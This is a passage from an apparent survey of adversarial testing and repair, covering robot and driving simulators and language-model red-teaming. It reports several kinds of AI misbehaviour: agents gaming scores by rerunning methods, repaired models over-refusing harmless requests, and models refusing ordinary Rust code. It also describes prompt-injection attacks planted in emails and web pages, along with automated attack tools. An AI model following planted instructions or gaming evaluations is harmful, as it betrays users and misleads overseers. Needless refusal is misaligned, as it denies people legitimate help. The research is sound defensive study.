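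Variations below 1 cm make up about 9% of the map, but 10,000 random runs would probably include none of them. About three quarters of random users have a variation between 5 and 8 cm. Distances between randomly placed bottles also cluster around the middle of their range. Random sampling covers rationality even less evenly, because a single stray point is enough to make a user look irrational. MAP-Elites reduces this problem by choosing among filled cells with equal probability, so once it has found one nearly perfect user, it returns to that user's cell as often as to any other filled cell.

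### A nearly perfect user and two bottles in line

Many of the failures were predictable. The arm sometimes went to the wrong bottle when the steering was very unsteady or the bottles were close together. But it also failed with users who steered almost perfectly, when they wanted a bottle that stood close behind the other one. The arm approached the front bottle on its way and stopped there.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this failure to the program's code. The robot estimates which bottle the user wants partly from the cost of reaching each one. This cost is constant at a distance but drops when the arm gets close to a bottle, which helps the user line up the gripper. As the arm passed the front bottle, the cost of reaching that bottle suddenly fell far below the cost of reaching the other, and the robot calculated that the front bottle was almost certainly the goal. The simulated user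 also pushed the joystick more gently when the arm was near the next point on the path, so the robot's pull towards the wrong bottle cancelled out the user's push towards the right one. When the researchers removed the drop in cost, the arm reached the right bottle. A real user could also have freed the arm by pushing the joystick as far as it would go, but would have had to work against the robot's pull.

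Other versions of the robot with the same drop in cost will probably have the same trouble, whatever else differs between them.

The researchers then reproduced some of the failures on a real arm, with a person operating the joystick. These trials showed that the failures could happen outside the simulator. They were demonstrations without counts, so they don't show how often ordinary users would run into them.

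Fontaine and Nikolaidis also used MAP-Elites to compare the original design with linear blending, which mixes the robot's command with the user's in fixed proportions, here 60% robot and 40% user. They put an obstacle between the arm and a single bottle. Blending caused many collisions, even with a nearly perfect user. If the user steered to the left of the obstacle and the robot to the right, the mixed command could send the arm straight into it. The original design had almost no collisions, and they attributed those few to delays in the simulator. Earlier theoretical work had predicted the weakness in blending, which makes the result more credible. The comparison rests on 20,000 scenarios with no repeat searches, but both designs faced the same kinds of scenario, which a comparison between rows of the table requires.

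### Replacing most of the simulation with predictions

The joystick task takes a few seconds to simulate, but longer tasks can take minutes, and 10,000 runs then require a lot of computing time. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2023), Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the outcome of a scenario without simulating it. A quality-diversity search first fills a map using the network's predictions. The program then runs a selection of those scenarios in the simulator, adds the true results to a second map, retrains the network on them and repeats the process.

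The network's early predictions are poor, so the search tends to pick scenarios that the network wrongly predicts will go badly. Simulating those scenarios corrects these errors. In *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, Nikolaidis (2024) explains that the combination works because a network needs varied examples to learn from, and quality-diversity search produces them.

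Bhatt and colleagues tested five methods, with 10,000 simulator runs each, on the joystick task and a longer task in which a person labels packages while a robot stamps them. Both versions of their method scored higher than random sampling and MAP-Elites on the joystick task and on the package task with one choice of measures. With another choice of measures, both versions did no better than MAP-Elites. The network saved time on the package task, where a run takes a couple of minutes, but on the joystick task its training and predictions took longer than the simulations they replaced.

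Fontaine and Nikolaidis's earlier map showed the arm working efficiently when the bottles were far apart and the user steered well. In the joystick experiments, the new method found failures in that region, while MAP-Elites again found none. Each cell of a map holds only the worst scenario found so far, so a region of successes may just be poorly explored.

### Searches that settle on one failure

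An optimiser that has found a failure may stay close to it, partly because many failures have the same cost. Every run in which the arm times out scores 10 seconds, so the cost doesn't indicate where to search next. Nikolaidis describes a newer algorithm, CMA-MAE, which gives each cell a threshold that new scenarios must exceed. The threshold rises as the search keeps finding high costs in that cell, so the search increasingly favours less visited cells.

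A search that starts from known failures can end up mostly finding them again. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three trained controllers, which park a car, keep a humanoid robot upright and steer a small car along a track. Each search method could simulate 50 scenarios. On the small car, a genetic search that started with old failures and altered them produced 36.8 failures on average, but 33.0 of these were exact copies of failures in the car's training log, and the rest were nearly all alike. A much simpler method used the same learned predictor to rank 3,000 random tracks, then simulated the 50 with the worst predictions. It found an average of 12.2 new failures of several different kinds. Comparing the methods by total failures would probably have favored the genetic search.

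A more accurate predictor doesn't always help. On the small car, the genetic search found slightly more new failures with some cruder predictors, perhaps because their errors moved the search away from old failures. Simple ranking was the best method on the small car but the worst on parking, where it found 6.6 new failures, compared with 14.5 for a method that improved one scenario at a time. All the methods did about equally well on the humanoid. Random testing found less than one new failure per 50 runs on the two cars and at most four on the humanoid.

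The number of failures can be misleading even when none are duplicates. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) tested a car's emergency braking for a pedestrian, with six repeats of each three-hour search. They confirmed all failures in a detailed simulator and grouped them by features such as speed and closest distance.

| Search method | Average failures | Share of groups reached |
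|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 17 | 23% |
| Detailed simulator only | 76 | 60% |
| Detailed simulator with learned predictions | 164 | 11% |
| SimFusion | 247 | 94% |

Learned predictions more than doubled the number of failures found but missed most of the groups. SimFusion instead learns to predict whether the fast and detailed simulators would agree about a scenario, and uses the fast one only when agreement is likely. The three hours exclude the time spent collecting training data, which was 7.4 hours for SimFusion in one case. With that time spread over six searches, SimFusion still needed only 62 seconds per failure, compared with 99 for the search with learned predictions.

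Random sampling can find about as wide a variety of failures as a guided search. In the driving tests of *Dynasto* (2026), a genetic search over starting conditions found slightly more patterns of failure than a random one, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 200 distinct failures fell into only about 12 patterns. For language-model assistants, including some in cars, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) reports that a search designed for variety roughly matched random sampling in variety while finding many more failures.

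### Choosing the measures in advance

Testers can use quality-diversity search without already knowing how a system fails, because the measures they choose don't have to include the cause of a failure. In the robot experiment, nobody had chosen the alignment of the bottles as a measure. Alignment could still vary within each cell, and the algorithm kept the slowest run, so it found the aligned bottles.

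The choice of parameters is a stricter limit. The simulated user never changed their mind about which bottle to pick up, so no search of those nine parameters could show how the arm would handle a change of mind. Each cell also keeps only one scenario, so if two different faults occur at the same distance and variation, the slower failure replaces the other.

Well-chosen measures can help diagnose failures. In one of the package searches, Bhatt and colleagues measured the highest probability that the robot gave to a wrong package. This let them identify slow runs in which the robot had understood the person correctly. In one such run, the probability never rose above 30%, but the robot's straight path took its arm close to the limits of its joints, and it had to stop and plan a new route.

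Each added measure multiplies the number of cells in the map, which is a reason not to include every measure that could matter. Adding a third measure with 25 steps to the original map would raise it from 2,500 cells to 62,500, which is more than six times the number of simulation runs. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest starting with a few measures, studying the failures, choosing new measures and searching again.

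Testers can also group failures after the search, as Sorokin and colleagues did, but then they have to choose which features to compare and how finely to divide the groups. Xu and colleagues avoided choosing a single number of groups by reporting results for every number from 2 to 40.

A map doesn't give a failure rate, whichever measures the testers choose, because it gives a nearly perfect user as much space as a typical one. A large area of failures may therefore correspond to very few real events.

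### Failures in the simulator and in the world

A search for failures will also find mistakes in the simulator. During development, Bhatt and colleagues' search found package positions that a real arm could reach but the simulated one could not, because the file describing the robot contained small errors, which they fixed. To check that other failures were real, they recreated four on a physical arm, with a person copying the simulated user's movements. Like the joystick trials, these tests showed that the failures were possible but did not measure how common they were.

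Tests in a simulator can also miss failures that would occur in the world. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested two driving systems with a small car on indoor tracks with obstacles, and ran the same tests in a simulator. One system turned camera images directly into steering commands. The other detected obstacles with lidar, which measures distance with light, and planned a path around them. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

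| Test | Simulated failures | Real failures |
|---|---|---|
| Camera system, harder course | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, harder course | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the harder course, a designer relying on the simulator would have chosen the lidar system, which performed worse in reality. In the unfamiliar room, the simulator would have given the designer no reason to prefer either system, although one failed every real run. The numbers are small, but a change from five failures out of five to none is unlikely to be due to chance.

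The main cause was the systems' perception. When the researchers gave the lidar system the true positions of the obstacles, it passed every run on the harder course, both simulated and real. They also drove the real car on the track while a program inserted virtual objects into its sensor data. These mixed tests produced the same number of failures as the real tests in all four cases.

More detailed simulation helps, but simulators tend to disagree on the scenarios that matter. Sorokin and colleagues compared a detailed simulator with a simpler one. The two agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another, but mostly on passes, and both reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. In a test where another car cuts in ahead, searches with the simpler simulator ran about 600 scenarios each without finding any failure that the detailed one confirmed. Searches with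 the detailed simulator found about 129 failures in 320 scenarios. SimFusion also missed some failures. When the researchers rechecked a sample of braking scenarios that it had passed using only the simpler simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes searches that use several simulators together. This can filter out errors specific to one simulator, but several simulators may share the same error. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), and warn that agreement between simulators does not show that they agree with physical tests. They also argue that how much the gap between simulated and physical tests matters depends on how testers use the results. A team looking for failures can retest each one on a real vehicle and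 discard the false alarms. Choosing between versions is harder, because the team won't retest failures that the simulator misses, and these may be more common in one version than in the other. The review calls for experiments on how accurate a simulator must be for simulated and physical tests to lead to the same choice.

Whether a simulator is realistic enough probably depends on the part of the system being tested. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test self-driving systems, reported particular trouble reproducing lighting, reflections and sensor behaviour. A simulator may be good enough to test how a car plans its path but not whether it detects a pedestrian in the rain at night.

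## Experiments that use the failures found to change the design

A list of failures helps a designer only if it leads to a better version of the system. The natural approach is a loop of finding failures in the current design, changing the design to remove them, and searching again. The second search matters because a repaired design can have failures of its own, as the 45 km/h car did on the slick road.

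A design change may remove the known failures without preventing failures in similar scenarios, a problem known as *overfitting*. It may also remove failures by stopping the system from doing its job.

### Drawing failures and designs in turn

Dawson and Fan automated the loop for systems that run in a simulator. Their method doesn't look for the single worst scenario or the single best design. It draws several of each at random, from distributions that favour the useful ones. For a given design $x$, the distribution of failures is

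$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{J(x,y)}$$

where $p_0(y)$ is the probability of scenario $y$ in use and ∝ means "is proportional to". The method draws a scenario more often if it is likely or if it is costly. Suppose that a mild gust has a cost of 1 for some drone, and a violent gust, which is ten times rarer, has a cost of 4. The three extra units of cost multiply the violent gust's weight by $e^3 \approx 20$, so the method draws it about twice as often as the mild one. The scale of the cost therefore matters. If the designer had multiplied every cost by ten, the method would draw almost nothing but violent gusts.

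Given a set of failures $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the distribution of repaired designs is

$$p(x \mid y_1, \dots, y_n) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i J(x,y_i)}$$

The minus sign gives more weight to designs with a low average cost across those failures. The designer sets $p_0(x)$ low for designs that are impractical or unwanted.

These formulas give only relative weights, but a standard technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo can draw from a distribution by comparing weights. The simplest version changes a scenario slightly at random and keeps the new scenario if its weight is higher. If the weight is lower, it sometimes keeps the new scenario anyway. For example, it keeps a scenario with half the old weight half the time. Accepting some lower-weight scenarios lets the search leave one failure and reach another. A second version also calculates which small changes would raise the weight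 fastest. This speeds up the search on larger problems but requires a simulator that a computer can differentiate.

The whole method works like this:

1. Draw a few designs and a few scenarios from $p_0(x)$ and $p_0(y)$. In the experiments there were five or ten of each.
2. Adjust the designs so that they do well in the current scenarios.
3. Pick the design that does best across all of them.
4. Adjust the scenarios so that they become likely, costly failures of that design.
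5. Go back to step 2, for between 10 and 100 rounds in the experiments. Return the best design and the latest failures.

The designer gets a forecast along with the repaired design, since the latest failures should indicate how badly it can still go wrong.

### Results on 100,000 random scenarios

Dawson and Fan tried the method on the drone and power-grid problems described earlier, among others. In the larger drone problem, 100 numbers described the flight paths of ten drones and 1,280 described the conditions they flew in, mainly the wind. The larger grid had 80 transmission lines, each with a 5% chance of failing. In a third problem, up to 12 robots had to search an area for up to 20 others. The searchers' paths were the design and the hiders' paths were the scenario. The design failed if any hider escaped detection.

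In the aircraft problem, an F-16 fighter jet has to avoid hitting the ground, starting at about 1,500 feet and usually in a dive. An existing controller couldn't keep the jet safe for every starting position. The researchers added a neural network that acts only at low altitude and treated its roughly 1,800 adjustable numbers as the design.

They compared their method with two others on the same budget of simulations. One optimised the design for randomly drawn scenarios. The other alternated between designs and failures, as theirs does, but always moved straight towards higher cost when looking for failures, so it tended to stop at the nearest bad scenario. They then ran each method's final design through 100,000 random scenarios to see whether the failures the method had predicted matched the worst outcomes.

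On the drone and grid problems, the final designs from both rival methods coped with every failure the methods had predicted, but still had a long tail of failures in the random scenarios. On the search problem, the local adversarial method predicted some useful failures and random training did not. Only Dawson and Fan's method accurately predicted how bad the worst cases would be.

The method found much better flight paths for the drones than either rival, but its search patterns were only slightly better than those from local adversarial search and no better than those from random training. Its settings for the power grid cost more when all went well but led to far fewer very bad outcomes. Random training sometimes produced designs with a lower average cost, which isn't surprising, because it optimises for ordinary conditions. A designer who cares about the average might reasonably prefer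 it, and the researchers suggest mixing random scenarios with the failures found. They say little about the aircraft results.

The 100,000 scenarios came from the same distribution, $p_0(y)$, that the method used during its search. The test therefore doesn't measure how the designs would perform if winds or line failures differed from what the researchers assumed, a limitation they acknowledge.

Two of the repairs also worked on real robots. Five hiders easily evaded three searchers using the original search pattern, but could not evade them once the pattern was repaired. After the second repair, a robot arm that had knocked over a bottle while pushing it aside pushed it without tipping it. The simulator used for that repair was very crude, treating the bottle as a cylinder on a flat surface. Both tests were demonstrations, with no failure rates reported.

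### A repaired car, in simulation and on the floor

In *RADIUM*, a follow-up that provides some failure rates, Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) extended the method to systems that steer by camera. They argue that retraining on failures that over-represent certain cases will overfit to those cases and can make the system less robust. They also warn against overconfidence, since a system can pass every failure case found so far and still be vulnerable to others.

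The original formula always gives more weight to a worse failure, so a few disasters can crowd out everything else. RADIUM changes it to

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{-[J^* - J(x,y)]_+}$$

where $J^*$ is the threshold for failure. The bracket stands for a function that equals $J^* - J$ when the system passes and levels off at −1 when it fails badly. A catastrophic failure therefore gets at most 2.7 times the weight of an equally likely one at the threshold, and beyond that point the search mostly favours failures that are likely to happen. RADIUM also looks for repairs that stay close to the original design.

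Dawson and colleagues used red-teaming to repair the controller of a one-tenth-scale car that has to overtake two others. They then tested the original and repaired controllers on random scenarios.

| Controller | Failures in 1,000 simulated runs | Failures in 20 real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% | 25% |
| Repaired | 0.6% | 5% |

The researchers describe the real car as five times safer, but the failure rates of 25% and 5% represent only five failures and one failure in 20 runs each. Even if the two controllers were equally safe, a gap this large would occur by chance almost one time in five. The difference found in simulation is much less likely to be due to chance. The simulator underestimated both controllers' failure rates by a factor of more than five, but it ranked the controllers in the same order as the real runs did. In Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco's tests, by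 contrast, a simulator favoured the wrong driving system.

In some of the simulated runs, the repaired controller avoided crashing by not attempting a risky overtaking manoeuvre. That may be good driving, but a car that never overtook anything would get a perfect score if only collisions counted, so a designer also has to check what the car can still do.

### Challenging a plan before anything runs

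Both methods need a simulator, so they can test only situations that its designers chose to include. RADIUM, for example, cannot find failures caused by loose cables unless the simulator includes them. In *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025) tried to catch such omissions earlier by having people and machines question a robot's plan together.

The design in this case is the robot's model of its task, which lists the possible states of the world and the actions the robot can take. Each round of red-teaming has three steps, and the team revises the model after each one. First, the team lists what each action could lead to in each state, so that it can rule out invalid transitions and prepare for unlikely ones. Second, it questions the assumptions that the robot can reach the conditions each action requires and that the action will have the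 expected result. Third, it asks broader questions, such as whether independent sources list failures in this kind of work.

These discussions took place without a robot, using a scripted chatbot to ask the questions and ChatGPT to propose changes to the model. ChatGPT made many suggestions but struggled to turn them into usable changes, so one author narrowed them down to between two and five at each step.

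The researchers tested the approach in eight settings, including a lunar habitat, house cleaning and two situations borrowed from films. After five rounds of questioning in each, they gave the models to a standard planning program with 50 tasks per setting. Each task began with randomly selected problems taken from outside documents. The planner solved 350 of the 400 tasks, ranging from all 50 in home repairs to 32 in protecting people from a nuclear attack. The success rate rose over successive rounds. In a separate ten-round test on a Mars mission, all three steps contributed to the improvement, which levelled off around the sixth round, when the discussions became repetitive.

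Solving a planning task is a weak test of safety, though, because the planner assumes that every action has the effect given in the model. If the team adds an action called "seal the leak", the planner can solve tasks that involve leaks even if a real robot couldn't seal one. The rising success rate is therefore evidence that the plans covered more hazards, but not that the responses would work.

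Sheetz and colleagues also ran 12 trials with real robots that had learned from the exercise which action suits which hazard. One robot responded correctly in all seven of its trials and the other in three of five. In the failed trials, the robot missed the hazard because changes in lighting affected how its vision software detected colours. Once a robot had detected a hazard, it always responded appropriately. The study compares the steps of the method with one another but not with an outside alternative, such as only asking ChatGPT for a list of hazards, so it is unclear how much the structured questioning added.

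### When more failures gave a weaker defence

AI agents read emails, web pages and documents on a user's behalf. In a *prompt injection* attack, an attacker plants instructions in that material to divert the agent from its task. Developers often defend against this with a version of the find-and-repair loop, in which an automated red-teaming tool collects attacks that work and the developer trains the agent to resist them. The natural choice seems to be the tool that finds the most working attacks.

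*PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) tested this assumption with two existing tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both use reinforcement learning, generating attempts and adjusting towards those that succeed. The researchers ran each tool against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 560 training tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith found 7,132 successful attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks, compared with 33% for RL-Hammer.

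They then trained each model on the attacks each tool had found, in two ways. In supervised training, the model learned to copy the actions it had taken when not under attack. In reinforcement learning, it got a reward only if it finished the user's task without following the planted instructions. They then tested the trained agents on 40 new tasks, using three attack methods not used in training. Two of these methods adapt to the agent and can make about 250 attempts per task.

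The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful of the three methods hijacked the agent. The last column is for a new tool that He and colleagues built.

| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's finds | PISmith's finds | New tool's finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
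| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but three of the four gaps between PISmith and RL-Hammer are only one or two tasks and could easily be chance. Even the largest gap, between 11 and 19, would arise about one time in ten between equally good defences, if we treat the two sets of tests as independent. The Llama results are also little help in judging whether more attacks make a better defence, because the two tools found almost the same number on that model, 1,783 and 1,671. Only the Qwen3-4B collections differed much in size, and there the larger one did worse with one training method and slightly better with the other. The experiment gives no sign that the 2,850 extra attacks helped much, but it is too small to show that they did harm.

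He and his colleagues think that many of the extra finds were rewordings of a few techniques. The reward for each success favors repeating whatever worked last time. Both tools include some incentive for variety, but it applies to the text, so a tool can satisfy it by rewording the same technique. An agent trained on a thousand versions of one technique may learn to resist only that technique.

To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe the technique behind each successful attack, and condensed the descriptions into a list of basic techniques. A language model then rated how fully the listed techniques explained attacks from one of the three new methods, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. If a tool kept finding useful techniques, this score should rise as its collection grew. For RL-Hammer, the score levelled off at about 0.20 on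 Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. For PISmith, it stayed flat or slowly fell after an early stage.

The downward drift is a little odd, because a collection can't lose techniques as it grows, so some of the drift must come from how the researchers condensed or rated the descriptions. They have not checked the ratings against human judgement, and they don't claim that a lack of variety is the only cause of the weaker defence.

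The new tool rewards a successful attack less if known techniques already explain it. Its scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77, and the attacks it found produced the best defence in all four setups. This fits the explanation, but the new tool also found the most attacks (8,299 on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama-3.1-8B), which could also explain the better defence. A cleaner experiment would train agents on equal numbers of attacks from each tool.

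The trained agents also became less useful. The Llama agent completed 40% of tasks with no attack involved before training, and about 16% after supervised training on attacks found by RL-Hammer or PISmith. An agent that abandons most of its tasks gives an attacker fewer opportunities, which may explain some of the low numbers in the supervised rows.

The full PIPETTE system therefore changes the training as well as the search. The agent learns to check whether anything it has read is meant to redirect it, and whether each action it plans serves the user's request. It also gets feedback on each word it writes, so it can learn which part of a failed attempt was the mistake. With this training, the Llama agent completed 41% of ordinary tasks, about as many as before. The more effective of the two adaptive attacks hijacked it on 1 of 40 tasks, down from 7. Among the larger models, the number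 fell from 28 to 2 for Qwen3.6-27B and from 37 to 4 for GPT-OSS-20B.

These agents have been through the loop only once. He et al. point out that a single pass can't reveal weaknesses that exist only in the trained agent, and they leave further rounds to future work.

### Repairs that held on unseen tests

Some AI developers want to rely on this kind of loop for much more capable systems. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that even if nobody can reliably build an AI system with the right goals, developers can learn to catch and fix those with the wrong goals. This works only if a fix removes more than the particular failures that revealed the problem.

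The largest experiment on this question had AI agents try to fix the failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of failure in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and making claims that a source doesn't support. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and could read each other's results. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour on one processor, and checked the scores.

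They knew which benchmarks would produce the scores but never saw the test questions, so they couldn't train a model on the answers. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$c = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9, for instance, has closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined the three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of 0. This scoring pushed the agents towards repairs that worked on every benchmark.

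Anthropic reports that the repairs closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues also hid one benchmark per failure from the agents, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten. The repairs held up in nearly all the automated audits, in which another model invents new conversations to provoke the failure. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

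The agents' best methods beat the best proposals from 28 human safety researchers on all seven failures that the humans worked on. But the humans had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. The comparison may therefore be better evidence of the value of repeated testing than of the relative skill of people and Claude.

The repairs made the models worse at following detailed instructions, but the check for lost ability did not detect this. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general ability, but their tests were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following detailed instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No single drop was large enough to fail the check, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten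 cases.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. The repairs closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, while the fully trained version that Anthropic released closed 72%. This test is weaker evidence that repairs carry over, because Sonnet 5 chose its solution using the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

Somebody already knew how to measure each of these failures, but many tasks in alignment research are hard to check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that automating these tasks could produce safety assessments that are convincing but badly wrong, even if the AI agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

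### Repairs that fit only the test

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when the agents have less information. One team tried to reduce prompt injection, guided by a single benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that measure the same failure, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, where the negative figure means the repaired model did worse than the original.

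They repeated this with three larger teams working on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to help with a harmful request. Each team made progress on a different benchmark. But on the benchmarks a team hadn't used, its best method changed the scores by an average of less than 0.03 in either direction.

A method could easily improve a model's score on a single benchmark by making it refuse more requests, so the researchers separately checked for this and rejected methods that made a model refuse too many harmless questions. Without this check, the rejected methods would have looked like the best repairs. They closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 95% on another, while the accepted methods closed only 29% and 43%. In the most extreme case, the model answered just 6% of harmless requests.

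Knowing a wider range of failures helps designers rule out more repairs that fix only a few of them. A change that fixes failures in several unrelated tests probably affects something they have in common. When the designer can identify the cause directly, as Fontaine and Nikolaidis did with their robot arm, one failure may be enough. Nobody can yet trace most language model failures to a cause this way, so developers have to rely on a variety of failures and on tests they didn't use to make the repair.

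Adding more examples of the same kind seems to help less than changing the training method. In one set of runs to reduce a model's habit of giving in to users, Chen and colleagues restricted agents to standard supervised training but let them create as much training data as they liked. The best method closed only 4.5% of the gap. Allowing one further technique, in which the model learns from a copy of itself, raised this to 18.7%, and removing all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. The researchers did only one run of each kind and didn't check these particular repairs on unseen tests.

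Optimising harder for known tests also brings diminishing returns outside those tests. For prompt injection, the researchers ranked the agents' methods by benchmark score and audited four of them, on a scale where 10 is the worst behaviour. The untrained model scored 8.7, a method from the bottom of the ranking 7.8, one from the middle 2.5 and the winner 2.1. For deception, the winner did no better than the method from the middle, and the one from the bottom was worse than no training. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to establish a general pattern, but in both cases the method from the middle had already achieved most of the improvement found in the audits.

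Some of the apparent progress near the top may be luck. A monitoring program flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had rerun the same method to try to get a better score. A designer who tries many repairs and keeps the one that scores highest benefits from luck in the same way, without meaning to.

A new test guards against this only until developers use its results to choose or change a design. Chen and colleagues used their held-out benchmark to decide which of the leading methods to audit and try on larger models. For those methods, a good score on the benchmark was no longer independent evidence, so they had to rely on the audit. A developer who repeats the cycle of testing and repair many times will keep needing new tests, because any test that influences a repair becomes one of the known cases.

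## Testing language models against their own written rules

Some developers of language models publish long documents describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Testers can check a model's behavior against these *specifications*. Because the specifications are written in ordinary language and have to cover almost any request, their rules may conflict or fail to settle a case. When a model breaks a rule, the fault may therefore lie in the model or in the rules. The difference matters because training cannot make a model obey two rules that contradict each other.

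### Four minutes to change trains

Suppose that a railway company gives its enquiry chatbot two rules:

- A: Always recommend the fastest route.
- B: Never recommend a route with less than five minutes to change trains.

Both rules are sensible, and for most journeys one answer satisfies both. They conflict when a passenger asks about a journey where the fastest route leaves four minutes to change. Recommending that route breaks rule B, and recommending another route or none breaks rule A.

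We can tell whether the fault lies with the chatbot or its rules by checking whether any possible answer would have satisfied every rule that applied. If the fastest route had left eight minutes to change and the chatbot had recommended a slower one, the chatbot would have been at fault, because a correct answer existed. With four minutes, no answer satisfies every rule, so retraining the chatbot can only change which rule it breaks. The company has to change the rules, for example by stating that B overrides A.

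When the rules contradict each other in a scenario, every design fails in that scenario's column of the table. But a column of failures doesn't prove that the rules are at fault, because every version of the chatbot might have misread the same timetable. Proving that the rules are at fault requires showing that no answer could have passed.

Rules can also have gaps. If a passenger who uses a wheelchair asks for a route, one version of the chatbot might mention that the lifts are broken at the station where the passenger has to change, and another might not. Both versions obey A and B, so the designer can't learn from a test against those rules that the first is better.

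### Requests that force a choice between values

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such problems on a large scale. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that a chatbot would struggle to answer without favouring one value over the other. Because neutral questions are often easy to answer diplomatically, it also wrote two versions in which the user leaned towards one of the values. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. Doing the task as asked conflicts with the interests of the business.

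This produced more than 410,000 usable requests, including about 300,000 that differed enough from one another to bring out different behaviour. Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI and one each from Google and xAI. For each request and each of its two values, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it), and the researchers used a model to match the real answers to these descriptions. If $r_i^v$ is model $i$'s score on value $v$, the disagreement is

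$$D = \max_{v \in \{1,2\}} \mathrm{SD}(r_1^v, \dots, r_{12}^v)$$

where SD is the standard deviation. The researchers counted 1.5 or more as high, which requires at least two answers to be three or more points apart. One unusual answer isn't enough. If eleven models score 3 and one scores 6, $D$ is only about 0.8. If six score 1 and six score 5, it is 2. More than 70,000 requests divided most of the models substantially.

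Zhang and colleagues then checked OpenAI's five models against the Model Spec, which was the only detailed public specification at the time. Three models from different developers judged each answer by majority vote. The table counts an answer as flagged if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | At least one model flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
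| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The study's main finding is that high-disagreement requests had 5 to 13 times the rate of specification violations, counting only cases where all five OpenAI models failed. The lower figure comes from comparing 5.1% with 1.1%. The upper figure comes from comparing the requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed most (9.7%) with those on which they disagreed least (0.7%).

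The researchers reason that if the rules are clear and five models give very different answers, at least one answer will probably be acceptable, so if all five fail, the rules may be at fault. But high-disagreement requests also cause more failures of every kind. When at least one model failed on a random request, all five failed 4.6% of the time. For requests that divided the OpenAI models, the figure was 6.2%, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. Disagreement is clearly a good way to find requests that cause failures, but these figures are little evidence of whether the rules cause them. The researchers' explanation could still be right, since varied answers should make it less likely that all five models fail.

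The Model Spec required models to assume that users have good intentions, and also to avoid giving dangerous help. When a request could serve either research or harm, and the list of forbidden topics didn't mention it, both answering and refusing seemed to break a rule. In another case, the difficulty was one of interpretation. When asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model emphasised fairness and another emphasised the market. The judges flagged both for not being objective, though it isn't obvious what an objective answer would have been.

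The study also found a gap in a case where a user in danger wanted to build a weapon for self-defence. All five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some models suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered nothing, but the judges passed them all.

In other cases the fault was clearly in the models. Several refused to write code using "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust, where the word refers to an ordinary feature. Smaller models fulfilled the request, so an acceptable answer existed.

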